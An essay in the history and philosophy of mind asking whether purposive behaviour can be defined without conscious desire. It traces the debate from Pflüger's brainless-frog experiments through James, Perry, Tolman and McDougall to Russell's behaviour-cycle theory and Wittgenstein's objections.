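# Can purpose be defined without conscious desire? Behaviourist, physiological and representational accounts of goal-directedness

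## Purpose, desire and representation

Behaviour is purposive, or goal-directed, when it occurs because of its bearing on some result. Examples are a person climbing a ladder to fetch a hat and a rat running through a maze for the food at the end. People ordinarily explain such behaviour by the agent's state of mind, saying that the agent wants the result and acts to get it. From about 1915, philosophers, psychologists and physiologists tried to define purpose by things an observer can check instead, and there is still disagreement about what such definitions leave out. An earlier dispute about purpose, in the 1850s, concerned frogs without brains.

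### The frog without a brain

Some vertebrates survive for months after losing the brain, and nineteenth-century physiologists often experimented on such animals. The German physiologist Eduard Pflüger described what headless animals can still do in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853) ("The sensory functions of the spinal cord of vertebrates"). His most famous experiment became a laboratory exercise, and *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) gives the steps. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, leaves the spinal cord intact, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. Typically the frog now wipes with another foot, or rubs its thigh against any surface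 within reach.

The first wipe need not trouble anyone. It could be a reflex, an involuntary response like a blink, in which a stimulus sets off a movement without any decision. The second wipe is harder. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), sets out the argument that Pflüger and his English ally George Henry Lewes drew from it. Suppose the irritated skin sets off the right leg as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun. Then the loss of the right foot should leave a stump waving in the air, and the left leg has no reason to stir. If the right leg moved *in order to* remove the acid, a switch to the left is just what one would expect. (James mentions in passing that the stump does sometimes wave in the air, and that the frog switches "often". So the result is messier than the argument would like.)

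Earlier defenders of Pflüger's view had pointed to how useful the headless animal's movements are. Pflüger thought this worthless as evidence, since a movement can be extremely useful with no consciousness behind it. He wanted a sign that would distinguish a useful mechanism from a willed movement when the two look identical. He proposed that a mechanism is finished once it has run through its phases, which it does in the same way even when changed circumstances prevent it from achieving anything, whereas a willed movement is finished only when it reaches its goal. The test is therefore to block the usual route to the goal and watch what the animal does.

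Pflüger also experimented on tails. He had derived a law from clinical cases in humans that a one-sided reflex contracts muscles on the same side as the stimulus. By this law, a flame held to the right of a salamander's tail should make the tail bend right, into the flame. The tails of headless salamanders and eels bent away every time, and so did a severed piece of tail propped between two needles. When he dosed eels with strychnine, causing convulsions that he took to be undoubted reflexes, their tails struck into the flame, often hard enough to put it out. He concluded that the spinal cord feels and wills on its own. He accepted the consequence that a kitten with a severed cord has two "souls", one in front of the cut and one behind it.

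The philosopher Rudolph Lotze thought that mechanism could do all of this. In an article on instinct, which Pflüger quotes at length to attack it, Lotze had argued that nature equips the body with ready-made groups of movements. The soul can start some of them, but it did not design them and often does not understand them. Lotze wrote that a man asked how to get a foreign body out of the windpipe is more likely to suggest cutting the windpipe open than coughing. Pflüger found this shallow, because even if one useful movement is independent of the will, it does not follow that all are. His logic is correct, but Lotze could rely on the weaker claim that usefulness can occur without will, which Pflüger had granted in his own preface.

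Lotze reviewed the book and still had to explain the case of the amputated foot (the review is reprinted in the third volume of his shorter writings, *Kleine Schriften*). His reply, as Klein reports it, was that the nervous system had been trained before the operation. On this view, the frog acquired its complex reflexes while it had a brain, and they outlast the brain. But brainless frogs also cope with situations they can hardly have met before. When an experimenter lays one on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on it, the other leg rises to the same odd position and wipes. A mechanism that steers the foot to wherever the skin is irritated explains this much better than a store of fixed habits does, since it would need no practice with the particular posture.

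Further experiments did not settle the dispute. Lewes argued that any outward sign of feeling and will can also be found in the headless frog, so we must either credit the headless frog with both or deny them to intact animals. The biologist T. H. Huxley took the second option in 1874. He said that the frog's acts are purposive, but that purposive acts are no evidence that consciousness controls anything. In his view, consciousness accompanies the body as a steam-whistle accompanies a locomotive, without influencing the machinery. James wrote that such arguments "can eat each other up to all eternity". Klein agrees, because each side brought its view of what counts as a mark of consciousness to the experiments rather than deriving it from them. Most physiologists had sided with the mechanists by the end of the century, and Klein thinks this was because research on reflexes was flourishing.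 By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon could tell students, with almost no argument, that "Purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements."

### James's test of mind

James needed a criterion for a more practical reason, to mark off what psychology should study. He began with iron filings flying to a magnet, which a poetically minded observer might call love. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it for ever and never go round the edge. Romeo also moves towards Juliet in a straight line if nothing stands in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs over it or finds another way to her. Romeo's end is fixed while his path can change indefinitely, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and it depends on accident whether they arrive anywhere.

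James's other pair of cases, which is closer to the physiologists' laboratory, compares air bubbles with a living frog. Bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an inverted jar. A frog under the same jar swims up, meets the glass, explores, then goes back down and escapes round the rim. James therefore takes the pursuit of future ends with a choice of means to be the mark of mind in a phenomenon.

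However, the physiologist Friedrich Goltz had found that frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often get out from under the jar too. James reports this and the acid experiment only to show that everyone relies on the same test, and declines to say whether the experimenters drew the right conclusions.

The test requires a fixed end and varying means, both of which an observer can see by watching the frog through the glass. James explains this pattern in intelligent agents by saying that the idea of the end they have not yet reached helps determine what they do. An observer cannot see such an idea, and the frog example does not settle whether the pattern could occur without one, or whether it would still count as purpose if it did.

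### The common account and its two ingredients

Most people would explain acting for a purpose much as James does. The agent pictures some state of affairs, feels a desire for it, and acts because of that desire. Bertrand Russell later rejected this account, but it is the natural starting point and fits the central human cases well. Someone who wants a glass of water usually knows what she wants, feels the desire, and would have stayed in her chair without that desire.

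A hungry rat makes a better test case, because we cannot ask it what it wants. An experimenter puts the rat in a maze where it must choose between a left and a right arm, with food at the end of the left one. On its first runs it takes wrong turns and has to back out of dead ends. After enough runs it goes left at once. If the experimenter blocks the usual passage, it may find another way to the food. Most people would readily say that the rat is running in order to get the food, but it is much less clear what they are claiming about the rat.

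A *goal* is the state of affairs at which behaviour is directed, whether or not anyone reaches it. The rat's goal, if it has one, is something like eating the food, and it can have this goal even when the experimenter has left the box empty. *Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that occurs because of its bearing on a goal. Theories of purpose differ mainly in what they take "because" to mean here.

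A *representation* is an inner state that stands for something, and that can do so wrongly or when the thing is absent. Its *content* is what it represents, for example "food at the end of the left arm" of a maze. If the food has gone, a rat with that representation is in error, whereas a stone rolling down the same arm cannot be. Beliefs and desires both have content, but a belief is supposed to match the facts, while a desire is supposed to bring about what it represents. A representation that is supposed to bring about its content is called *directive*. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*, and it extends to things that do not exist, as when someone hopes to find a unicorn. The term is easily confused with doing something intentionally, but a belief about last week's weather has intentionality without anyone doing anything on purpose.

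A *conscious desire*, finally, is a felt want whose object the agent is aware of. This puts two ingredients into one package. There is the feeling, and there is the content, what the want is a want for. An analysis of purpose can keep both or discard either. Applied to the rat, the options look like this:

- Keep both. The rat pictures the food, feels a craving for it, and runs because of the craving.
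- Drop the feeling and keep the content. Some state of the rat's nervous system stands for food at the end of the left arm and directs its running accordingly. Whether the rat feels anything is a further matter.
- Drop the content and keep the feeling. The rat suffers an unpleasant restlessness that keeps it moving until it has eaten. The restlessness is not *about* food, any more than an itch is about scratching.
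- Drop both. The rat's movements vary and persist until it has eaten, and then they stop. Having the goal consists in some such pattern, whatever does or does not go on inside.

An argument against one of these options may not apply to a similar one. Suppose the rat runs just as hard to a box that turns out to be empty. Someone who drops content must explain what the running was directed at, since there was no food there. Someone who drops only the feeling can say that the rat represented food as being in the box, because representations can be wrong. But a philosopher who thinks that a want must be felt will object to the second option as much as to the fourth, however good the evidence that rats represent where food is.

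The frog dispute largely failed to separate consciousness from representation. Pflüger and Lotze argued about whether the spinal cord is conscious, and hardly about whether anything in it represents the acid or its removal. A spinal cord might represent the location of the irritated spot without feeling anything, or feel pain without representing anything. James's "idea" of the end is a conscious state that also has content, so his test doesn't show which of these properties makes behaviour purposive.

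### Goals and functions

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it does not seek anything. The distinction between having a function and seeking a goal matters because ordinary speech uses words like "purpose" and "for" for both. We say that the heart beats for the sake of the circulation and that the rat runs for the sake of the food.

A function is what a part or trait is there to do, whereas a goal is what behaviour is directed towards. A heart that stops pumping has something wrong with it, but a rat that looks for food and reaches an empty box may be working properly and just be unlucky. A goal also does not need a corresponding function. A man can spend his weekends collecting matchbox labels without having an organ or instinct that exists for that purpose.

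James makes nearly the same distinction when he discusses digestion, secretion and the growth of plants. These processes are useful to the organism, and most people suppose that automatic machinery produces them. He calls this merely outward teleology (explanation by ends). Lotze's cough is another example, at least when it is involuntary, because its function is to clear the windpipe even in people who don't know that.

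Everyone in the frog dispute could accept that wiping has a function, presumably protecting the skin. The open question is whether the brainless frog's wiping also has a goal. A definition of purpose that does not distinguish functions from goals implies that every heart and kidney has a goal, which is a fair reason to reject it.

### Why purpose looked unscientific

If we explain the rat's left turn by the eating that follows, we seem to explain a cause by its own effect. The eating has not happened when the rat turns, so it cannot move the rat's leg, and if the box is empty it will never happen. According to James, no one now supposes that ends pull iron or air towards them from in front, as people once imagined. In those cases the end is a passive result, pushed into existence from behind by conditions that were already present.

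The common account has a good reply to this. The rat's desire for the food and its picture of the food cause the turn, and both exist before it, so no future event has to act on the present. But this reply puts the cause inside the rat's mind, which led to the other complaint, that only the subject can observe a feeling, and a rat cannot report its feelings.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* recounts that early experimental psychologists trained observers to report on their own experience, but laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. One notorious disagreement was over whether thoughts occur without images. Meanwhile, Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs and Edward Thorndike's with puzzle-solving cats were producing regularities that anyone could measure. In 1913 the American psychologist John B. Watson proposed that psychology study behaviour instead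 of consciousness. Anyone who accepted both this proposal and the common account of purpose had to exclude purpose from psychology along with feelings.

The objection that feelings are private applies to representations only if representations have to be conscious. The psychologists who later overthrew behaviourism reintroduced inner processes, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as public and objective, unlike the private processes that Watson had banned. If some state of the rat's brain represents food at the end of the maze's left arm, an experimenter may be able to find evidence of it without knowing whether the rat has conscious experience.

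## Perry, Tolman and Russell on purpose as observable behaviour

Watson's proposal of 1913 seemed to make psychologists choose between studying behaviour and talking about purpose. Several writers sympathetic to behaviourism thought they could do both, because they took purpose to be an observable feature of behaviour. One was the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, a student of James and later his biographer. *The once and future behaviorism* (2014), a blog post on the history of the movement, reprints part of a 1921 article in which Perry defends the approach in general. He pointed out that when psychologists stopped talking about the soul, they gave up a theory of what the soul is but lost no facts about mental life. He expected the same to happen with consciousness. A sensible behaviourist would keep everything that people discover by introspection, and would give up only the theory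 that introspected sensations are the units that make up the mind. Perry thought a reflex or a habit in an animal was a better place to begin than a mind examining itself, which is unusually complicated.

So Perry did not deny that people feel desires. He thought that one could say what purpose is without starting from the feeling.

### What is the organism doing?

The psychologist Edwin Holt, Perry's colleague at Harvard, had already proposed in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915) that anyone who studies an animal should first ask what it is doing, and leave its nerves and muscles until later. To find out, one looks for the object or situation of which the behaviour is a *constant function*, which is roughly whatever the behaviour varies with. A hen sees a hawk and clucks to her chicks. She stops if someone shoots the hawk or removes the chicks, so she is responding to a situation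 that includes both. A man walks past Holt's window, but his walking does not depend on the window. He may be going to the theatre, or he may be a journalist whose movements are really adjusted to the society column he will write about the evening. Further observation would show which.

Holt applies the same test to rivers. He thinks it inaccurate to say that a river flows towards the sea, because removing the sea would not change the river's course, whereas removing the next lower level of ground would.

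This is a good way of excluding bystanders such as the window, and it requires no access to anyone's mind. The journalist is harder for it than Holt admits, though. The column does not exist while he is walking, and if the newspaper burns down that night it never will, so his steps cannot vary with it as the hen's clucking varies with the hawk. Holt had noticed that people also adjust their bodies to things they hallucinate, and wrote of such things that "in some sense or other they are there", which hardly helps. (Israel Scheffler later turned goals that do not exist into a general objection to behavioural definitions.)

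A falling stone also seems to pass Holt's test, because its motion is a constant function of the position of the earth's centre. But Holt reserved the word "behaviour" for cases in which a stimulus releases energy that the organism has stored, and what happens next depends on something outside the organism. A plant that turns its leaves to the sun meets both conditions, while exploding gunpowder fails the second, because the explosion, once started, depends only on the powder. Holt also identified the will with behaviour of this sort, so that a man who avoids draughts thereby wills to avoid them. Perry wanted to know what would entitle us to say that the man moves *in order to* avoid them.

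### Why a tendency is not a purpose

One old idea is that purposive events depend on the future, as mechanical events depend on the past. Perry, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), considers an argument that the two kinds of dependence are the same. A law of nature covers later states as well as earlier ones. If a stone falls from rest according to *v* = *gt*, where *v* is its speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time, we can calculate from its present speed how fast it will be moving in a second or how fast it was moving a second ago. On this argument, mechanism and purpose may be a single relation that we can read in either direction.

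Perry replies that *t* stands for time that has already passed. The stone's speed at each moment depends on how long it has been falling, and would be the same even if a ledge stopped it immediately afterwards. We can infer the past from the present here only because the present depended on the past.

Perry also rejects the more modest suggestion that a process has a purpose when it tends towards some notable end state. A ball that is slowing down tends towards rest, and cooling water tends to become ice. We notice these end states because something new appears in them, but the state of rest does no more to make the ball slow down than any of the speeds it passes through on the way. Perry applies the same reasoning to the second law of thermodynamics, according to which the energy of the universe tends to spread out until it can no longer do any work. This tendency would be a purpose only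 if each change of energy happened at least partly *because* it was a step towards that condition. Similarly, an organism's tendency to grow until it is mature is not by itself better evidence of purpose than water's tendency to freeze.

Perry draws a condition from his discussion of tendencies and uses it throughout. An event happens for the sake of a result only if it happens because it has that result and not some other.

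### Adjustment, and what it lacks

Some processes in the body look much more promising than a falling stone. When working muscles give off too much carbon dioxide, breathing speeds up, and when a particle lodges in the larynx, coughing removes it. Perry calls this *compensatory adjustment* and expresses it in a formula:

O1 + Ea − Or = O1

Here O1 is the organism's initial state, Ea is the change that the environment makes to it, and Or is the organism's response. The formula balances only if Ea and Or are equal. For example, if the environment raises some quantity by five units, the response lowers it by five, and the organism returns to its initial state. Perry adds that the environment must vary independently of the organism, and that the organism must use its own energy reserves to respond, so that the disturbance only triggers the response.

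This lets Perry separate a tendency to *reach* equilibrium from a tendency to *maintain* it. An ordinary clock reaches equilibrium by running down. A self-winding clock resembles an organism in having an additional mechanism that restores the mainspring's tension whenever it is exhausted. A candle flame recovers its shape after a gust of wind, but it does not resemble an organism, because it does nothing to counteract the wind and recovers only because the gust has stopped. A house with a furnace and a thermostat does counteract cold. Perry regards it as irrelevant that people design thermostats, since he sees no reason why such a mechanism could not have arisen naturally.

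Perry extends the scheme in two ways. The first covers growth, in which an organism moves through an ordered series of states until it is mature, rather than returning to its old state. Perry writes the environment's contribution in Roman numerals and the organism's in Arabic ones, and gives the series I + 1 = 2, III + 0 = 3, V − 1 = 4, II + 3 = 5, and so on up to 10. At each step, the organism makes up the difference between what the environment contributes and the next state in the series. The second covers actions that begin before there is anything to correct. When a bird sets off south on a cool autumn day, its first wingbeats compensate for nothing, but the whole flight compensates for the whole winter because the bird avoids the cold it would otherwise have suffered.

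Perry thinks we cannot conclude that the bird flies south in order to avoid the winter. All these processes have the form E + R = C, where E is what the environment does, R is the response and C is a constant result, or the next term in an orderly series. If we know the rule and the stimulus, we can calculate the response. So the response happens because of the stimulus, and the result is what the two add up to. For the response to happen because of the result, E + R would have to occur when it leads to a certain result M, and not occur otherwise.

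The thermostat lacks any sensitivity to the results of what it does. If an electrician connects it to an air conditioner instead of a furnace, it will make the house colder whenever the house gets cold, and it will do so all winter. It closes the switch because the room is cold, regardless of what happened the last time it did so. The same might be true of an instinct. Perry notes that natural selection could preserve automatic responses that happen to promote survival. That would give the bird's flight a function, but not yet a goal.

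Still, Perry did not insist on this terminology. He said that one could sensibly call the thermostat's temperature good and an open window bad, and that "the important thing is to distinguish principles, and not to label them." He thought it more useful to keep the vocabulary of purpose for adjustments that an organism can modify.

### Docility and expectation

In *Docility and Purposiveness* (1918), Perry identified the modifiable kind of adjustment with *docility*, an old word for teachability. A docile animal keeps the acts that lead to a result and drops those that do not. His example was a cat in one of Thorndike's puzzle boxes, cages with food outside and a door that opened when the cat made some simple movement, such as clawing at a loop of wire. A cat new to the box bites, squeezes and claws at everything until it hits the loop by accident. After enough trials it goes to the loop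 at once. According to Tolman's *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Perry called this teleological mainly because the cat selects the successful act and rejects the others.

Docility comes much closer to meeting the condition that thermostats fail. The trained cat claws at the loop because doing so gets it out. If Thorndike had connected the door to a lever, the cat would have learned to press the lever. The cat's behaviour depends on what works, and we can test this by changing what works and watching the cat.

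But "because clawing gets it out" is ambiguous. On its twentieth trial, the cat claws at the loop before the door opens, and the door will not open if someone has disconnected the loop. The cat claws because clawing opened the door on nineteen earlier occasions. One could define purpose by this history alone, but Perry also wanted something present in the agent. He repeats a provisional definition from his earlier 1917 paper: an action is purposive when its agreement with the agent's expectation determines it. The cat claws at the loop because it expects this to open the door.

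That is a sensible thing to say about the cat, but it makes the cat's expectation a representation, because the cat also expects the door to open when the loop is disconnected, and then it is wrong. Treating the expectation as a purely bodily readiness, such as muscles tensed to spring through the gap, doesn't avoid this, because we would still have to say what the cat is ready *for*, and that is an event that may never happen. Perry's definition therefore seems to let us drop the conscious feeling from the common account of purpose but keep the content, or at least Perry needs to explain how to do without that content.

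### Tolman's cat that never learns

Edward Tolman, a psychologist at the University of California, acknowledged that he had taken most of his idea from Perry, but he thought Perry demanded too much. He asked readers to imagine a cat that never improves, taking as long to escape on the last trial as on the first. On every trial it still "hits about until it gets out", and Tolman thought this was enough to say that it hits about in order to get out.

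Tolman compares a human being to a slot machine, with stimuli as the pennies and responses as the sweets that come out. Unlike an ordinary slot machine, a human being can produce different responses to the same stimulus at different times, depending on their internal state. Tolman calls such a state a *determining adjustment*. Adjustments such as hunger, anger and curiosity each make a particular group of acts ready to occur, so that a person handles an object when curious and smashes it when angry. One adjustment can also depend on another. A man's leg movements may depend on a walking adjustment, which depends on his anger at a business rival he is on his way to confront, which depends in turn on his concern for his business.

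Tolman was impressed by how disorderly the resulting acts are, even in instincts with a reputation for precision. He quotes a description of a male bird building a nest in a zoo in 1915. The bird bit at the air, the bars of its cage and the bare earth. It picked up twigs, dropped them, and threw one out of the nest. When it pulled at a tangled twig, it dragged many others out too. It eventually produced a neat nest. Thorndike's kittens were equally disorderly. Tolman thinks that each movement has an ordinary cause, usually whatever part of the cage the previous movement has brought the kitten up against. The behaviour is purposive because the movements continue until one of them leads to a response that removes the original stimulus. For the kitten, that stimulus is hunger, which ends when the door opens and it eats.

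On this view the adjustment supplies the purpose, the acts are the means, and the purpose is fulfilled when one of those acts removes the adjustment. Tolman emphasises that all this is as mechanical as a slot machine, and that one could in principle predict every movement from the cage and the kitten's condition.

Does the cat that never learns have a purpose? Persistence guarantees that the result affects when the cat stops, but not which movements it makes, because each scratch is a response to whatever the cat has just bumped into. A fly that buzzes against a window until it happens to find the gap is similar. Some people will say that the fly is trying to get out and others that it is merely restless, and I doubt that its behaviour on a single afternoon will settle the question. Docility is better evidence of purpose because the result then affects the choice of movement as well. Tolman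 could fairly reply that an animal can want something during an experience without learning from it, as people with severe amnesia do when they look for their glasses.

Tolman also discusses thought. A man trapped in a burning hotel may rush about like the kitten, but he may also stop and think. He sees a door and imagines going through it, then the corridor behind it, then the stairs at the end, and he acts once he imagines a way out. If he had not found one, he would have gone back in his mind and tried something else. Tolman defines such thoughts as internal presentations of stimuli that are absent now but would be present if the man carried out the action he has in mind. Tolman leaves what these thoughts feel like to introspective psychologists and philosophers.

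Tolman's explanation separates the feeling in conscious desire from its content, and needs only the content. The man takes the corridor because he represents stairs at the end of it, and he may die because there are none. The kitten is supposed to act purposively without either the feeling or the content.

### Tolman and McDougall

Tolman returned to the subject in *Behaviorism and Purpose* (1925) and in his book *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), where docility has a much larger place. On his mature view, a rat's running has food as its goal when the rat persists until it gets to the food and its running is docile relative to the food, so that it tries different routes and comes to prefer the shorter ones. He thought that this purpose is present in the behaviour, not inferred from it by an observer, and that a description of the running that left out the food would be incomplete.

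The British psychologist William McDougall looked at much the same facts and drew a different conclusion. In his *Outline of Psychology* (1923) he listed several marks of purposive behaviour:

- the animal moves with a certain spontaneity, and is not simply pushed;
- it goes on after the stimulus that started it has ceased;
- it varies the direction of its movements;
- it stops when it has brought about a particular kind of change;
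- it prepares for the situation that it is about to produce;
- it gets better at all this with repetition.

Tolman could accept almost every mark on the list. He identified purpose with the behaviour itself, whereas McDougall took the behaviour as evidence of a mental striving towards an end that the animal foresees, however dimly. Further observation of the rat cannot show who is right, because both men expect it to behave in the same way.

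McDougall and Tolman disagree about possible cases. If somebody built a machine with every mark of purpose on the list, Tolman would have to call it purposive, while McDougall could say that it only looked that way. McDougall can more easily account for a paralysed man who longs to leave his bed, since the man is striving even though he cannot act. Tolman would have to appeal to what the man would do if he could move, which is reasonable but goes beyond reading the purpose off the behaviour. Tolman's advantage is that his claims about rats can be tested. If the rat runs just as eagerly when the path leads nowhere near the food, and never changes its ways, then the food was not its goal. McDougall's inner striving does not help us predict what the rat will do unless he says more about how striving works.

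### Russell's behaviour-cycle

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the most precise and most radical definitions. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), he rejected as "radically mistaken" the ordinary view that a desire is an attitude towards something we imagine. On that view, hoping for rain and expecting rain are different attitudes to the same content, an image of rain. Russell admitted that he could not refute the view by logic, but he offered facts that he thought would make it less and less attractive.

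Russell drew partly on psychoanalysis. A person may sincerely say that he wants A while an observer sees that his actions are likely to produce B. Russell's example is punishment. People have an impulse to hurt those they hate, so they come to believe that such people are wicked and that punishment will reform them. This belief lets them act on the impulse while thinking that they are leading sinners to repentance. Freud's followers usually said that the real desire was hidden in an unconscious part of the mind, but Russell thought that most people were simply ignorant of their vindictive impulses, as they were of the exponential theorem. He held that we discover our own desires as an astronomer discovers the motions of the planets, by studying what happens, and that a desire is "a causal law of our actions" rather than something we can find by introspection.

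This is good evidence that people can be wrong about what they want, but much weaker evidence that wanting has no content. The psychoanalysts whose cases Russell borrows explained them by unconscious desires *for* something, so their desires still had content. Russell objected that the supposed wishes become harder to believe in the deeper the analysts dig. That may be true, but it does not rule out the shallower ones.

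Russell gave more weight to animals. When we see that a dog is hungry, he says, we think we infer its state of mind and then predict what it will do. We could skip the "detour through the animal's supposed mind" and predict its behaviour in the next minute from its behaviour in the last. A hungry animal is restless, sniffs, goes where it has found food before, eats, and perhaps lies down to sleep. Nesting birds go through a longer sequence of the same kind. They mate, build a nest, lay eggs, sit on them and feed the young. Russell thinks a bird doing this for the first time cannot foresee where it will lead. It performs each act because it has an impulse to that act, which he describes as "an impulsion from behind, not an attraction from the future".

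The example of the birds supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. A young bird surely has no thought of preserving its species, but preserving the species is a function of nest-building and may not be the bird's goal at all. We cannot tell from the example whether the bird represents the twig it is looking for, or the gap in the nest where the twig will go. Perry, more cautiously, divides the same sequence into smaller units such as nest-building and food-getting, which makes it much harder to argue that the bird has no aim because it does not know the final outcome.

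With these facts in place Russell defines his terms. They are worth having in full, because the objections turn on details:

- A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of an animal's voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until it has caused it, unless death, accident or a new behaviour-cycle interrupts. By "accident" he means that purely physical laws take over and move the body mechanically.
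- The *purpose* of such a cycle is whatever result ends it, normally through a temporary state of rest, provided that nothing has interrupted the cycle.
- An animal *desires* the purpose of a behaviour-cycle while the cycle is in progress.
- *Discomfort* is a property of a sensation or other mental occurrence. An occurrence has it if it stimulates voluntary or reflex movements that tend to produce some more or less definite change, where this change involves the end of the occurrence itself.

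*Pleasure* is the counterpart of discomfort. A pleasant occurrence stimulates either no movement or only movements that tend to prolong it. Russell distinguishes discomfort from pain, which is a particular sensation like heat or cold. Tickling the sole of someone's foot can cause plenty of discomfort without pain.

Russell's last definition seems to return to inner feelings, and he says when introducing it that he is leaving behaviourism aside for a moment. Hunger begins with an uncomfortable sensation that makes us restless and sensitive to the smell of food. This is close to the option, in the case of the rat, of keeping the feeling and dropping the content, since the discomfort keeps the animal moving until it has eaten and only looks as if it were about food. But Russell defines discomfort by what it causes, and leaves open whether uncomfortable sensations also share a special felt quality.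 His definition therefore does not guarantee that a desire feels like anything.

### Conscious desire as desire plus a belief

Russell allows that we often know what we want. He defines a *conscious* desire as one accompanied by a true belief about its purpose, which is the state of affairs that will bring rest and end the discomfort. If the belief is missing or false, the desire is unconscious. Only experience can teach us what ends a given discomfort, so mistakes are normal. They are rare with hunger, because we have all eaten before, and common with sexual desire in people who have little experience of satisfying it.

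Beliefs of this kind can also create desires. Russell describes a man whose lover has rejected him. He wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit that she has hurt him and too civilised to admit that he is vindictive. He is restless, and concludes that he wants to travel round the world. This belief makes him uncomfortable about not travelling, so by the definition he now desires to travel, and he goes. The East disappoints him until he hears that someone has rejected her, and then he suddenly finds the tropical islands delightful. Russell thinks that many complaints about the vanity of human wishes arise in this way, because people satisfy a secondary desire while the primary one keeps them restless.

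The story is convincing, and any theory of desire ought to be able to account for it. But it makes consciousness more than the "mere spectator" that Russell elsewhere calls it, since the man travels round the world because of his mistaken belief. Russell has moved content out of the desire and into a belief about the desire, and he promises to analyse belief in later lectures. Whether he has eliminated representation therefore depends on whether that analysis succeeds.

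### Rivers and cliffs

Russell himself raises an awkward case. Water in a river keeps moving until it reaches the sea, or a place it could leave only by going uphill, and then comes to rest. Russell says we don't attribute a desire for the sea to the river, because physics explains the water's motion. He adds that if we knew more about animals, we might explain their behaviour in the same way and stop attributing desires to them.

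This is an odd thing for him to say, because if a physical explanation removes desire, then desires are only a name for our ignorance of physiology, and the definitions have not explained what purpose is. Perry and Tolman avoid this problem by allowing that purposive behaviour may be entirely mechanical. Baumann makes a similar point about thermostats in *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback* (2020). A thermostat also acts until a certain result occurs and then rests, so Russell needs a principled way to exclude it. If the reason is that we can explain it mechanically, it is unclear why we couldn't explain an animal mechanically too. In his closing summary Russell adds that the special properties of nervous tissue must help to cause the movements. This excludes rivers and thermostats only by stipulation, since it specifies what purposive things are made of without explaining what makes them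 purposive.

Docility is a better answer, because a river doesn't try out channels and keep those that reach the sea. It deepens its bed wherever enough water flows, just as readily when the channel leads to a salt lake in the desert.

The other case is an animal that falls off a cliff. It struggles in the air until it hits the ground, then lies dead and still. This behaviour also consists of restless movement until a result occurs, followed by rest. Russell gives two reasons why nobody says that the animal wanted to hit the ground. The fall is obviously mechanical, since the animal's centre of gravity moves exactly as it would if the animal were dead, and animals that survive a fall tend not to repeat it.

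Russell could also have said that the struggling does not cause the landing. His definition requires movements that *tend to cause* the result, and the struggling has no effect on it. The remark about survivors is more interesting, because it describes what Perry calls docility. Russell relies on docility to get the right answer about the cliff but leaves it out of his definition.

### The punch in the stomach

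Ludwig Wittgenstein, Russell's former student, made the best-known objection in his posthumously published *Philosophical Remarks*, which Griffin (2015) quotes in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*. Suppose I want to eat an apple, and someone punches me in the stomach so that I lose my appetite. The punch ends my apple-seeking, so if the purpose of a behaviour-cycle is whatever ends it, I wanted the punch all along.

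Griffin points out that Russell had used a very similar argument. In a 1913 manuscript he criticised James for explaining knowledge by where an idea leads us. Russell imagines that he wants to be with his dog, sets off for the next street to look for it, and on the way falls into a coal-cellar that the dog has also fallen into. He has found the dog, but nobody would say he knew where it was. Griffin changes the story so the dog is not in the cellar. The fall still ends the search, so by Russell's later definition the cellar should be what he was looking for.

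A defender of Russell can first appeal to the clause about interruptions, since a punch looks like an accident and a cycle interrupted by an accident has not reached its purpose. But Russell defines an accident as purely physical laws causing mechanical movements, as when an animal slips. The punch has its effect by making me feel sick, which involves my nervous system as much as hunger does. Or suppose that someone secretly puts a pill in my tea that removes my appetite, and I sit down contentedly with a newspaper. No mechanical movement has occurred, and I haven't started on anything more urgent. My discomfort has ended in rest, but I never wanted the pill.

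Stressing the word "tending" seems more promising, since searches for apples do not tend to end in punches. Russell defines purpose by the result that actually ends the cycle, but Griffin is willing to amend this to the result that tends to end it. He then finds that the amended definition presupposes what it should explain. How often cycles like this one end in a fall into a cellar depends on whether we count searches for dogs, walks along streets with open coal-cellars, or walks by people thinking about philosophy. Statisticians call this the problem of the reference class. We can choose the right class if we already know that the man is looking for his dog, but that is what the definition was supposed to establish.

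Tolman's version handles the original punch better. For him, a purpose is fulfilled only if an act released by the adjustment itself removes the stimulus. If a kitten's bruises frighten it so much that it forgets about food, fear has replaced its hunger rather than satisfied it. Likewise, the punch was another person's act, not one that my hunger released. This also deals with the pill. The case is less clear if I reach for a neighbour's apple and he punches me for it. An act that my hunger released then leads to the end of my hunger, and Tolman would have to explain why it led there in the wrong way.

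Docility also explains this case. The next time I am hungry I will look for apples again, perhaps in a different garden, and I will not look for punches. Whatever the punch did to my appetite, it does not make me more likely to repeat what led to it. I think this is the strongest reply available to a behaviourist, and it adds little to the theory, since Russell had already appealed to the same fact about animals that survive a fall. It works less well for desires that come once in a lifetime. Someone who wants to see Halley's comet may get no second chance to show what he has learned, so the behaviourist must appeal to what he would have done.

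Wittgenstein also had a deeper objection. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students, he remarks that Russell's use of the word "wishing" leaves no room for a person who wished for an apple but was satisfied by a pear. People do say this about themselves, and sometimes it is true. Baumann explains this by distinguishing what *fulfils* a desire from what *satisfies* it. Suppose Annie wants a ham sandwich. If she gets one, her desire is fulfilled, even if she is still hungry and regrets ordering it. If she gets a cheese sandwich and is delighted, she is satisfied, but her desire for ham is unfulfilled. Russell's theory is about satisfaction, and we have to wait and see what satisfies us. Wittgenstein thinks the wish itself already settles what would fulfil it, so a wish for an apple would be fulfilled by an apple even if there were none left in the world.

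Docility does not solve this problem, because it too depends on what satisfies the agent. If Annie enjoys the cheese, she may order it in future, and a patient observer will correctly conclude that cheese suits her better. It does not follow that she wanted cheese on the first day.

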